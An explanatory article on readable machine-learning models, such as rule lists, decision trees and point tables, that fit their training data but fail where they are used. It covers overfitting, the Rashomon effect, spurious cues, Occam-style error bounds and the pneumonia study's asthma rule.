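# Readable but wrong rules learned by AI, and why people believe them

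## What a readable model is, and what it means for one to be wrong

Machine learning builds predictive models from examples. Many models now in use, especially large neural networks, consist of so many numbers that nobody can follow how they arrive at a particular answer. Other methods produce models a person can read, such as a short list of if-then rules, a tree of yes-or-no questions, a table of points, a few lines of logic or code, or a rule in plain English. Doctors, courts and lenders use readable models, partly because a user can see where an answer came from and overrule it.

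A rule that anyone can read may still be wrong. It can fit every example it was learned from and then fail on new patients, in another city or a few years later, while still seeming sensible to its readers. We need to define what a readable model is and what makes one wrong before we can answer whether readability makes people follow wrong advice and whether it helps them notice that the advice is wrong.

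### Four kinds of readable model

A readable model is a learned model whose full decision procedure a person can read and apply by hand. A *rule list*, for instance, is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, learned one from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. In plain words it runs:

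- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

A 19-year-old man with a clean record gets a "yes" from the top line. A 19-year-old woman with one prior offence matches only the last line and gets a "no". The program that produced this list also certifies, for the training data only, that no other list built from the same candidate rules would score better on a measure that combines mistakes with a penalty for length.

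A *decision tree* arranges questions so that each answer leads either to another question or to a classification. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* gives a small one that distinguishes three species of iris. If the petal is no longer than 2.45 cm, the tree classifies the flower as *Iris setosa*. If the petal is longer, the tree classifies the flower as *versicolor* when the petal is at most 1.75 cm wide and as *virginica* when it is wider. To grow such a tree, a program tries every useful cut-off on every measurement, keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed, and repeats the step within each group. The iris tree uses only two of the four available measurements and misclassifies 4% of the 150 flowers used to grow it.

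An *additive model* gives each feature of a case its own score and adds the scores to a constant. In the notation of *BAM* (2026), a paper on these models, feature $x_i$ contributes $f_i(x_i)$ and the constant is $\beta_0$, so the total is $\beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_m(x_m)$. The simplest additive models are point tables. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces one called CHADS2, which doctors use to estimate stroke risk. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A 78-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes has three points, which corresponds to a risk of 5.9%. The risk is 1.9% with no points and 18.2% with all six. A panel of experts chose these points, so CHADS2 is not strictly a learned model, but Ustun and Rudin built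 a program that learns tables of the same form. It searches for small whole-number points that fit the data while using few features.

An *induced logic program* is a set of logical rules that a program has inferred from examples and background facts. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, introduce the idea with four people. Alice and Bob build lego for a living, while Claire and Dave are estate agents. Alice and Claire enjoy lego. Alice is happy (a positive example) and the others are not (negative examples). From these facts a system can infer:

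`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so a person is happy if that person builds lego and enjoys it. Another of their programs, learned from three examples such as "machine" paired with "e", finds the last letter of a word. If only one letter remains, the program returns it; otherwise, it drops the first letter and repeats. Both programs fit all their examples. The last-letter program is right for every word, whereas the lego program was learned from only one example of a happy person, and the form of the programs doesn't show this difference.

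A model's form does not guarantee that it is readable, either. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) counted how many conditions a reviewer would have to go through to check a whole model. For a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, a popular kind of additive model had more than 12,000. Each piece is simple, but nobody would apply the whole model by hand.

### Training data, test data and distribution shift

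The *training data* are the examples a program uses to build a model. The *test data* are examples held back from that process to check whether the model has memorised quirks. With enough questions, a tree can sort all 150 irises correctly, but the extra questions fit quirks of individual flowers rather than differences between species. This fault is called *overfitting*, and it can be detected by testing the tree on new flowers.

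In practice, people usually split one body of data at random into a part for training and a part for testing. Both parts come from the same source, so the test can't check whether that source is representative of the wider population. The American Mathematical Society's article gives an example. In the late 1970s, researchers in San Diego followed 215 heart-attack patients and recorded 19 variables for each. From these data, Leo Breiman and colleagues built a tree with three questions, about the lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, age, and a fast heart rhythm called sinus tachycardia. The tree identified patients at risk of dying within 30 days more accurately than any other known test. The article notes that the exercise depended on the 215 patients being representative of heart-attack patients in general.

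*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people use it on. It can happen when the mix of cases changes. Suppose two hospitals use the same triage rule, and in both it errs on 2% of patients under 65 and 60% of older ones. In the first hospital, 5% of the patients are older, so the overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. In the second, 70% are older, so the overall error is 0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 60%, or 42.6%.

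The link between features and outcome can change too. If a new treatment saves most patients with low blood pressure, a rule that uses low blood pressure to predict death becomes wrong, even though the same sorts of patients keep arriving.

### The definition of a readable but wrong rule

A standard way to make this exact is to treat data as draws from a probability distribution. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, describe a dataset as pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$, sampled from a joint distribution over the two. Let $P$ be the distribution that the training data came from, and $Q$ the distribution of cases where people use the rule. For a rule $f$, the error under each is the probability of a wrong answer:

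$$\mathrm{err}_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big(f(x) \neq y\big), \qquad \mathrm{err}_Q(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big(f(x) \neq y\big)$$

A rule is *readable but wrong* when a person can apply it by hand, $\mathrm{err}_P(f)$ is at most some small limit $\varepsilon$, and $\mathrm{err}_Q(f)$ is at least some larger limit $\delta$. The limits depend on the task. An error of 10% may be excellent for sorting flowers but unacceptable for deciding which heart patients to send home.

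Both $\mathrm{err}_P$ and $\mathrm{err}_Q$ have to be estimated. The share of mistakes in a random test sample from $P$ estimates $\mathrm{err}_P$, while estimating $\mathrm{err}_Q$ requires labelled cases from the place of use. An overfitted rule has low error on the training examples but high error under $P$, so an ordinary test sample reveals its mistakes. A readable but wrong rule passes that test because its error under $P$ is also low.

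The formulas count all mistakes alike, and some applications need weights. Breiman and colleagues, for their heart-attack tree, set the cost of declaring an endangered patient safe against the cost of the opposite mistake at 8 to 3. Point tables need a different measure, because they give a risk instead of a yes or no. Ustun and Rudin take the predicted risk $p_i$ of each person $i$, compare it with the share $\bar{p}_{s_i}$ of people with the same score who actually had the event, and average the gaps:

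$$\mathrm{CAL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| p_i - \bar{p}_{s_i} \right|$$

A table whose average gap is small under $P$ but large under $Q$ is wrong in the same sense as a rule list whose error is low under $P$ but high under $Q$.

### Comprehensible, justifiable, plausible, correct

People who call a rule "interpretable" may mean any of several properties. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) separates three of them and defines each by comparing two models. A model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer constraints from the reader's prior knowledge. It is more *plausible* if a user is more likely to accept it as satisfactory or right.

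Their example of a gap between these properties is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The model is completely comprehensible, since anyone with a calendar can apply it correctly, but it is hardly justifiable, because nothing people know about weather suggests that temperature depends on whether the date is odd or even. The model that tomorrow will be about as warm as today has a different gap. It is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but someone who wants a forecast explained may not accept it as an explanation.

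For Fürnkranz and colleagues, a rule must be comprehensible to be justifiable, and justifiable to be plausible. This fits a reader who knows the subject. But a reader who knows little about it knows few constraints that a rule could violate, so by the same definition almost any rule is justifiable to that reader.

The fourth property, *correctness*, means low error where people use the rule. None of the other three definitions includes it, so a rule can score high on all three and still give wrong answers. In the definition of comprehensibility, a "mistake" means failing to follow the model, so a person who faithfully applies a false rule makes none. Justifiability depends on what the reader already believes, and plausibility depends on what the reader will accept.

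Plausibility and correctness can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A city that has hosted the Summer Olympics has a high quality of living. | An applicant with five years in the same job will repay the loan (learned in a town whose one big employer has since closed). |
| **Implausible** | A city with at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000 has a high quality of living. | The temperature rises on odd-numbered days. |

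The loan rule is invented. The city rules are real output from a learning system. Fürnkranz and colleagues reproduce them and report that users rated the Olympic rule highly and the rule about bands and airlines poorly. The city rules are in the "right" column because they separated good cities from bad ones well in the data they were learned from.

Readers doubt an implausible rule whether it is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the doubt leads them to check it; a learned rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying was noticed because it looked odd. If the rule is right, they lose some time or, at worst, reject a useful rule. When a rule is plausible but wrong, the reader has no reason to object, and testing doesn't reveal the error because the test sample comes from $P$. The loan officer in the invented case would see a sensible rule and a good test score. Only outcomes from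 the place where the rule is used would reveal the error, and those arrive late, after borrowers have stopped paying. Some outcomes are never observed, because applicants whom the rule turned down have no loans to repay.

### Unfaithful explanations and surprising truths

A readable but wrong rule is easy to confuse with a bad explanation of an unreadable model. Engineers often attach explanations to models that nobody can read. One common tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour around a single case. Such an explanation is separate from the model and can misdescribe it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive a user into believing that the model follows a rationale it does not follow. The same concern applies to language models' explanations of their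 own answers, which the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes as highly plausible but questionably faithful.

A readable model does not have this gap, because the rule on the page is the procedure that produces the answer. When such a model is wrong, its rule does not match the world. Finding that fault requires comparing the rule with outcomes, rather than comparing an explanation with the model behind it. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers assess explanations, separates the correctness of an explanation from the correctness of the prediction it explains, and adds that people cannot tell the two apart by eye. The two faults are independent, since a faithful explanation may describe a bad prediction and a poor explanation may accompany a good one.

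A surprising rule need not be wrong. Another of the poorly rated city rules uses the number of records made in a city. Fürnkranz and colleagues grant that this number is not obviously part of the quality of living, but they find a correlation reasonable, since cities with recording studios may well be comfortable places to live. How surprising a rule is depends on the reader's expectations, which do not affect $\mathrm{err}_Q$.

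A rule like this can still mislead someone who acts on it. A council that subsidised recording studios to make its city more pleasant would be mistaking a sign of a pleasant city for a cause. Angelino and colleagues give a similar warning about their own rule lists. They call the lists "predictive only" and unfit for making policy, because the lists are not causal models and do not account for the consequences of mistakes.

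### Rule sets that readers can misread

Recent work shows that a reader can also be mistaken about what a readable model does, not just about whether it is right. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) looks for two defects in rule sets, which, unlike rule lists, have no order. Two rules with opposite predictions may apply to the same case. A rule may also contain redundant conditions, which could be removed without changing any prediction.

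Their toy example has both defects, overlapping rules and redundant conditions. One rule predicts 1 for anyone who has a salary, is older than 10, weighs more than 80, has the colour blue and has a size other than 140. Another predicts 0 for anyone with a size above 120 and a weight below 85. A salaried adult with the colour blue, size 130 and weight 82 satisfies both, so the prediction depends on a tie-breaking procedure that appears in neither rule. The first rule's age condition is redundant because only people of 18 or over have salaries in this example. Its size condition is redundant because a further rule predicts 1 for salaried people of size 140. Someone who read only the first rule would wrongly conclude that a size of 140 counts against a prediction of 1.

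Siala and colleagues then examined rule sets produced by standard software. About 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped in rule sets from a package called Orange, and 99% did in those from another package, Boomer. Overlap is less of a fault in Boomer, which is designed to build many rules whose effects add up. For both figures, a pair counts as overlapping if any conceivable case satisfies both rules, even if no such case ever occurs.

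Decision trees have no overlap, because every case follows exactly one path, but they do have redundant conditions. Of 196 classification trees that the researchers grew with scikit-learn, a widely used library, 175 contained conditions that other branches of the tree made unnecessary. On average, these made up a third of the conditions in those trees. Removing them would not change any prediction, so they don't affect whether a tree is right. But a person who cites the conditions on a path as the reasons for a decision will often cite some that played no part in it. Siala and colleagues proved that when a rule set built from simple "feature equals value" conditions has neither overlap nor redundant conditions, the conditions of the rule that applies form a minimal sufficient reason for the answer, which a person can read directly from the rule. Otherwise, finding such a reason is computationally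 hard in general.

Krishnamoorthy found overlap among actual cases as well. In a model of crab measurements from RuleFit, a method that adds up weighted rules, two rules with opposing weights each covered 38 training specimens and shared 36 of them. Up to 35 rules applied to a single crab. Rule lists avoid this overlap, but each line applies only if every line above it has failed, so a line copied out of a long list can mean something else on its own. Krishnamoorthy does not regard any of this as mathematical error and is concerned instead with how much mental work it takes to trace a prediction. The counts measure a model's structure, not the effort of reading it, and Krishnamoorthy says studies with actual readers are still needed to find out how far such defects slow or mislead an expert.

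## Why a wrong rule can fit the training data perfectly

A learning program searches through candidate rules and keeps one that matches its examples. That rule can still be wrong. The program may have tried so many candidates that some matched by luck. Several different rules may fit the examples equally well. The examples may also come from a setting where a misleading sign happens to predict the right answer. Testing on held-back data usually exposes a lucky rule, but it often doesn't reveal the other two problems.

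### Searching through many rules

Suppose a dataset records 50 yes-or-no features for each case, and a program considers every rule of the form "predict yes if these three conditions hold, otherwise predict no". There are 19,600 ways to choose three of the 50 features. A rule can require a yes or a no for each, which gives eight rules per choice and 156,800 rules in total.

If ten cases are labeled by coin toss, no feature predicts the labels. Each rule has a 1 in 2 chance of matching any one label, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. On average, about 153 of the 156,800 rules (156,800 ÷ 1,024) will therefore fit all ten cases. These rules are short and readable, but each will be wrong on about half of all new cases labeled the same way.

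The number of rules that fit varies widely around that average. A rule with three conditions predicts "no" for most cases, so it is more likely to match labels that are mostly "no". If the features are coin flips too, about 120 rules fit on average when the labels are three yeses and seven noes, but only two or three fit when there are five of each.

With 20 cases, a rule's chance of matching every label falls to one in 1,048,576. The average number of rules that fit by luck drops to 0.15, so the chance that any rule fits is at most 15%. The problem returns if the program can write longer rules. There are about 67.8 million rules with exactly five conditions, and on average 65 of them fit 20 coin-flip labels.

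Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that a program with no limit on its number of rules can always fit a contradiction-free training set perfectly. It can turn each example into a rule so specific that it covers only that example.

Lucky rules are a case of overfitting, and testing them on new cases from the same source exposes them. If someone checks the 153 rules against ten more coin flips, an average of 0.15 of them will still fit. But if an analyst tries rule after rule on the same test cases until one passes, those cases have become part of the search. So how much to trust a rule depends partly on how the analyst found it. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos accounts for this by computing a rule's expected error from the search steps that led to it. Two versions of the method made a rule learner significantly more accurate.

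### Different rules that fit the same data

More data eliminates rules that fit by luck, but more than one rule may still fit. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in the 1950s. He called an object *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two rules predict different colors for every emerald first examined after that date.

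Which rule looks simpler depends on the vocabulary. "Grue" can seem artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered this objection with a partner term, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, bleen otherwise", and would find "green" artificial. Goodman's solution was that people rightly prefer terms with a long record of use in predictions, which he called entrenched. A learning program has no such record unless its designers build one in, and its vocabulary is the set of columns they put in the dataset.

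A wrong rule can fit ordinary training data perfectly. *Inductive logic programming at 30* gives an example with four people, Alice, Bob, Claire and Dave, of whom only Alice is happy. The learned rule is that people are happy if they build lego and enjoy it, but the rule that people are happy if their name begins with A fits the data just as well.

Statisticians know a practical form of this as the *Rashomon effect*. Breiman (2001) named it after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of one event, and described it as "the multiplicity of good models". With 30 variables, there are 142,506 ways to pick five for a model. Many of these models may be almost equally accurate but differ in which variables matter. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a modeller could not determine which of them generated the data.

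Researchers make the idea exact by defining a *Rashomon set*, which contains every model in a class $H$ whose loss is within a small margin $\theta$ of the best. The loss combines mistakes with a penalty for complexity:

$$R(\theta) = \Big\{ f \in H : \mathrm{loss}(f) \le \min_{g \in H} \mathrm{loss}(g) + \theta \Big\}$$

Decision trees are one of the few kinds of model for which a program can list the whole set of good candidates. Until recently, someone first had to convert every measurement into fixed yes-or-no questions. *ArborEnum* (2026) removes that restriction, and its experiments showed that coarse questions can miss many good trees and some important features. Full lists take a lot of memory and computing time, so *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) offers a much faster approximation that regularly recovers almost the entire set. Such lists can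 also help guard against relying on a single rule.

Models that fit the same data equally well can look quite different. The well-known Mushroom dataset describes 8,124 mushrooms, of which 3,916 are poisonous. Fürnkranz and colleagues reproduce two rule lists that a program learned from this dataset, using a different scoring formula for each. Both lists cover every poisonous mushroom and no edible ones, so neither makes any mistakes.

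One list relies mainly on smell. It has 11 rules, most with a single condition. Its first rule, that a foul-smelling mushroom is poisonous, covers 2,160 mushrooms. That rule and the rules for pungent and creosote smells cover two thirds of the poisonous mushrooms. The other list does not use smell. It has seven rules with 35 conditions in total, and its first rule covers 2,192 mushrooms that have a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring.

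On the mushrooms in the dataset, it makes no difference which list a person uses. A foul-smelling mushroom that matched none of the seven descriptions would be poisonous by the smell list and edible by the other. Dried specimens that had lost their smell could slip past three rules of the smell list. The 8,124 records can't settle which list would do better on such mushrooms, because both have already classified every record correctly. (Whether people find short or long rules more convincing is a separate matter.)

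### A marker that works in only one hospital

Suppose nurses in hospital A put a red sticker on the files of patients who worry them. The sticker correctly predicts whether a patient turns out to be seriously ill 95% of the time. In hospital B, a red sticker marks a meal plan, so it predicts illness correctly only 50% of the time, no better than a coin flip. A sound rule based on blood pressure and breathing rate is right for 90% of patients in both hospitals.

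A program that learns from hospital A and compares the two rules will pick the sticker rule, because it makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 patients there and the sound rule makes 100. A random test sample from hospital A gives the same ranking. In hospital B, the sticker rule makes 500 mistakes per 1,000 patients, and the sound rule still makes 100.

Collecting more patients from hospital A makes the program more likely to choose the wrong rule. If the two rules make errors independently, the sound rule scores better in about 7% of samples of 100 patients, and almost never in samples of 1,000. Including patients from hospital B can correct this. If a share $a$ of the training cases comes from hospital A and the rest from hospital B, the sticker rule is right in $0.95a + 0.5(1-a)$ of them. This falls below the sound rule's 90% once more than 1/9 of the cases, or about 11%, come from hospital B.

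*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) defines the two kinds of feature by splitting the input into a part $x^c$ and a part $x^s$. For a *core* feature, the distribution given the label is the same in training ($P$) and in use ($Q$), so $P(x^c \mid y) = Q(x^c \mid y)$. For a *spurious* feature it changes, so $P(x^s \mid y) \neq Q(x^s \mid y)$. In the example, blood pressure is core and the sticker is spurious. Nobody can establish this from hospital A's data alone, because the definition compares $P$ with $Q$.

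Real systems have made the same kind of error as in the sticker example. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on markers in the images. These markers differed between hospitals and happened to correlate with how common pneumonia was in each. They add that validation and test data often contain the same false cue as the training data.

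### The guarantee behind a perfect fit

One argument for trusting short rules rests on a theorem about the reverse of the counting example. If a program chose from few candidate rules and had many examples to match, a perfect fit is unlikely to be luck. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter in Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's textbook on learning theory, proves this in a few lines.

Call a rule bad if its error under $P$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and gets $n$ independent examples right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. If the program chooses from a set $H$ of $|H|$ rules, the chance that any bad rule in it fits all the examples is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Set this equal to an acceptable chance of failure, $\delta$ (here a probability, not the error limit in the earlier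 definition of a readable but wrong rule), and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in $H$ that fits all $n$ examples satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_P(f) \le \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For the 156,800 rules with three conditions, $\ln|H|$ is about 11.96. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.00. The table gives the largest error the bound allows for these rules and for the 67.8 million rules with five conditions.

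| Examples fitted | Three conditions | Five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 20 | 75% | no guarantee |
| 100 | 15% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

For ten examples the formula gives a bound of 150%, which is uninformative, as we would expect when 153 rules can fit ten coin flips. With 1,000 examples the guarantee is strong even if we allow longer rules. Allowing two extra conditions multiplies the number of candidate rules by more than 400 but raises the bound by only 0.6 percentage points.

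The theorem requires the analyst to fix $H$ before seeing the data. An analyst who searched all 156,800 rules but presented the chosen rule as the only one considered would set $|H| = 1$ and claim an error of at most 0.3% from 1,000 examples, when the correct bound is 1.5%. The 95% confidence applies to the procedure as a whole. Concluding that a particular rule has a 95% probability of being good would take a further step of reasoning.

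The theorem also assumes that $P$ and $Q$ are the same. The proof multiplies probabilities of a right answer under $P$, the source of the examples, so it limits only the error under $P$. Suppose the red sticker had matched the outcome for all 1,000 patients in hospital A. The bound would then correctly limit the sticker rule's error there to 1.5%, but its error in hospital B could still be 50%, whatever the values of $|H|$, $n$ and $\delta$.

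### The dispute over simplicity

*Occam's razor* is the principle that we should not assume more than we need. In machine learning, it usually means choosing the simplest model that fits the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) recounts that Blumer and colleagues published a bound like the one above in 1987 under the title "Occam's Razor". Many people have taken such results to justify the principle.

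The error bound is tighter for simpler rules, meaning those with shorter descriptions, because there are fewer of them. There are $2^b$ strings of $b$ bits, so a program limited to rules with 100-bit descriptions has at most $2^{100}$ candidates. If one of them fits 1,000 examples, the bound on its error is about 7%, compared with about 70% for 1,000-bit descriptions.

But the proof uses only the number of candidates. Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) shows this with a deliberately absurd set of rules. It numbers all possible rules in some order and allows the program to consider only those whose number is $m^{m^m}$, where $m$ is a prime no larger than the number of examples. The smallest of these numbers is 16, the next is above seven trillion, and the one after that has more than 2,000 digits, so nearly all the permitted rules are enormously long. With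 1,000 examples, only 168 rules are permitted, and the chance that any rule among them with an error rate of 1% or more fits every example is below 1%. These rules get a better guarantee than the 156,800 short ones because there are fewer of them.

A classifier that outputs yes wherever $\sin(\alpha x)$ is positive has a short formula with only one adjustable number, $\alpha$. Yet with the right $\alpha$, it can match any pattern of labels on arbitrarily large sets of points, so a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that the rule will hold for new points. In lecture slides for the course *Learning From Data*, Abu-Mostafa notes that people call a single hypothesis simple, while the proofs concern the simplicity of the whole set of hypotheses.

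In 1999, Pedro Domingos attacked the popular reading of Occam's razor by separating two claims. He accepted the first, that simplicity is a goal in itself, by which he meant a preference for models that people can understand. The second is that, of two models with the same training error, the simpler will make fewer mistakes on new cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that he judged this claim false in both theory and practice, and they cite several studies in which more complex models did better. Webb's *Occam's Razor in Machine Learning* offers as evidence software that systematically adds branches to finished decision trees and lowers their prediction error. To avoid overfitting, Domingos recommended constraints drawn from knowledge of the subject.

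The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg defends simplicity in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). He argues that training error is a reliable guide to error on new cases only if the learner searches a simple *class* of rules. A class is simple if it has limited capacity, measured by the largest number of cases that it can label in every possible way. Unlike the length of a rule, this measure does not change when someone rewrites the rules in another vocabulary, so Goodman's "grue" and "bleen" pose no difficulty. But the class still has to contain a good rule, and only knowledge of the subject can suggest whether it does.

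A sequel, Sterkenburg (2026), extends the argument to programs that search simple and complex classes together. Such a program should add to each rule's training error a penalty that grows with the capacity of the rule's class. Under a standard form of the penalty, the preference for simplicity weakens as data accumulate. In the counting example, a five-condition rule must beat the best three-condition rule by about 4.9 percentage points of training accuracy before the program prefers it when there are 100 examples, by 1.5 points when there are 1,000, and by 0.5 when there are 10,000.

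Sterkenburg does not assume that the world is simple, because the penalty is a strategy for learning that can work well even when the truth is complicated. The argument doesn't imply that the simpler of two equally fitting rules is generally better, so it is compatible with Domingos's rejection of that claim. Limiting the search protects against rules that fit by luck, but the fact that a particular rule is short is not evidence that it is true. Sterkenburg acknowledges that distribution shift threatens the guarantee, because the "true" error it refers to is defined for one distribution.

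A more practical argument for simple models is that choosing one may not reduce accuracy. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites proofs that noisy tables of data tend to allow simple models that perform about as well as complex ones. But this is accuracy on data like the training data, and the sticker rule in hospital A would also be accurate on such data.

### Learning methods that prefer simple features

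*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each training image joined a simple cue, a handwritten digit, to a complicated one, a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 always came with a truck, so either half was enough to classify every image. The neural networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks and several standard remedies did not fix this. The 2026 work reports that networks do pick up information from the photographs, and that a different way of analysing their training can recover it.

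A small mathematical model shows how a worse cue can beat a perfect one. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), each case has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two features. The core feature is $\beta_c y$, which always reveals the label. The spurious feature is $\beta_s a$, where $a$ equals $y$ with probability $\alpha$. The sizes $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ say how strongly each feature shows up in the input. When a simple linear model starts training from zero, its first step moves each weight in proportion to the average product of the feature and the label. That average is $\beta_c$ for the core feature and $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1)$ for the spurious one, so the spurious feature gets the larger weight when

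$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

For a cue that is right 95% of the time, this happens once the cue is about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. In simulations from the same work, the model's behaviour changed at the predicted point.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains how the amount of data affects which model a learner picks. It treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. Writing down a model $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits, and its imperfect predictions add an average of $D(p)$ bits for each of $N$ cases. The learner picks the model with the lowest total, $L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$.

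Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spurious model needs 100 bits plus 0.30 bits per case, and a sound model needs 400 bits plus 0.10 bits per case. A third model recognises which hospital each patient came from and exploits local habits, so it may fail at a hospital that wasn't in its training data. It needs 2,400 bits plus 0.05 bits per case. If a preference for simplicity means choosing the model with the smallest total, it leads to the spurious model below 1,500 cases. Between 1,500 and 40,000 cases it leads to the sound model and protects against the hospital-recognising one, which has the smallest total above 40,000 cases.

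Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with a misleading colour and a small watermark that revealed where the image came from. As the training set grew, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. Under this theory, though, more data from hospital A would not make a network switch from the red sticker rule to the sound rule. The sticker rule is both shorter and more accurate in hospital A, so it has the lower total for every $N$.

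The training method also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared two ways of adjusting a network's weights on images of digits with a misleading pixel added. The method that more strongly preferred simple features did better when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained in larger steps relied less on spurious features across a wide range of datasets.

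These experiments concern neural networks, which develop a bias toward simple features during training. Programs that learn readable rules often have such a bias built into their objective. Angelino and colleagues, for example, penalized rule lists for their length. Suppose a program scores each list by adding its error in percentage points to its number of lines, then picks the list with the lowest score. In hospital A, a one-line sticker rule with 5% error scores 6, and a sound three-line list with 4% error scores 7. The program picks the sticker rule, even though the sound list is more accurate on the training data.

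## Documented rules and trees that fitted their data and failed

The red sticker in hospital A was an invented example, but researchers have documented real rules that fitted their data and were wrong for their intended use. The best-known one comes from a pneumonia project in the 1990s.

### The asthma rule

The project aimed to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting who would die. The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia who were discharged from 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, or died there. They included 46 findings from each patient's first 48 hours, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma, but none that recorded treatment.

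The database also contained no patients treated at home, so the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and wanted trials before anyone relied on the predictions. All eight methods did well on held-back patients from the same hospitals. Of the 30% of patients each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

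One program in the project learned if-then rules. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that it produced a surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. When the team asked the project's doctors about the rule, they said that asthma was a serious risk factor but that the pattern was probably real. They thought asthmatic patients probably noticed breathing trouble early and came in sooner, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, possibly straight to intensive care. If so, the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

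An example with invented numbers shows how such a rule can be true of the records and deadly as a guide:

| | Patients | Deaths with usual hospital care | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With asthma** | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 300 (30%) |
| **Without asthma** | 9,000 | 990 (11%) | 1,350 (15%) |

The hospital's records contain only the first two columns of numbers. They show that patients with asthma die less than half as often as the others, and a random test sample from the same hospital would show the same pattern. If the hospital frees 1,000 beds by sending home the group with the lowest recorded risk, it sends home the asthmatic patients, and 250 more people die. Sending home 1,000 typical patients without asthma would cause 40 more deaths.

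Caruana points out that the same rule would suit an insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get. The insurer's cases come from $P$, the distribution behind the training data. A hospital that acts on the rule changes the care, which creates a new distribution $Q$ where the rule is wrong.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died. They trained an additive model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They measured its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. The additive model scored 0.857, slightly above a random forest (0.846), which combines too many trees for anyone to follow.

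The additive model again learned that asthma lowers the risk. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower it, which nobody in the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, and proposed removing or editing these parts of the model if further investigation confirmed this.

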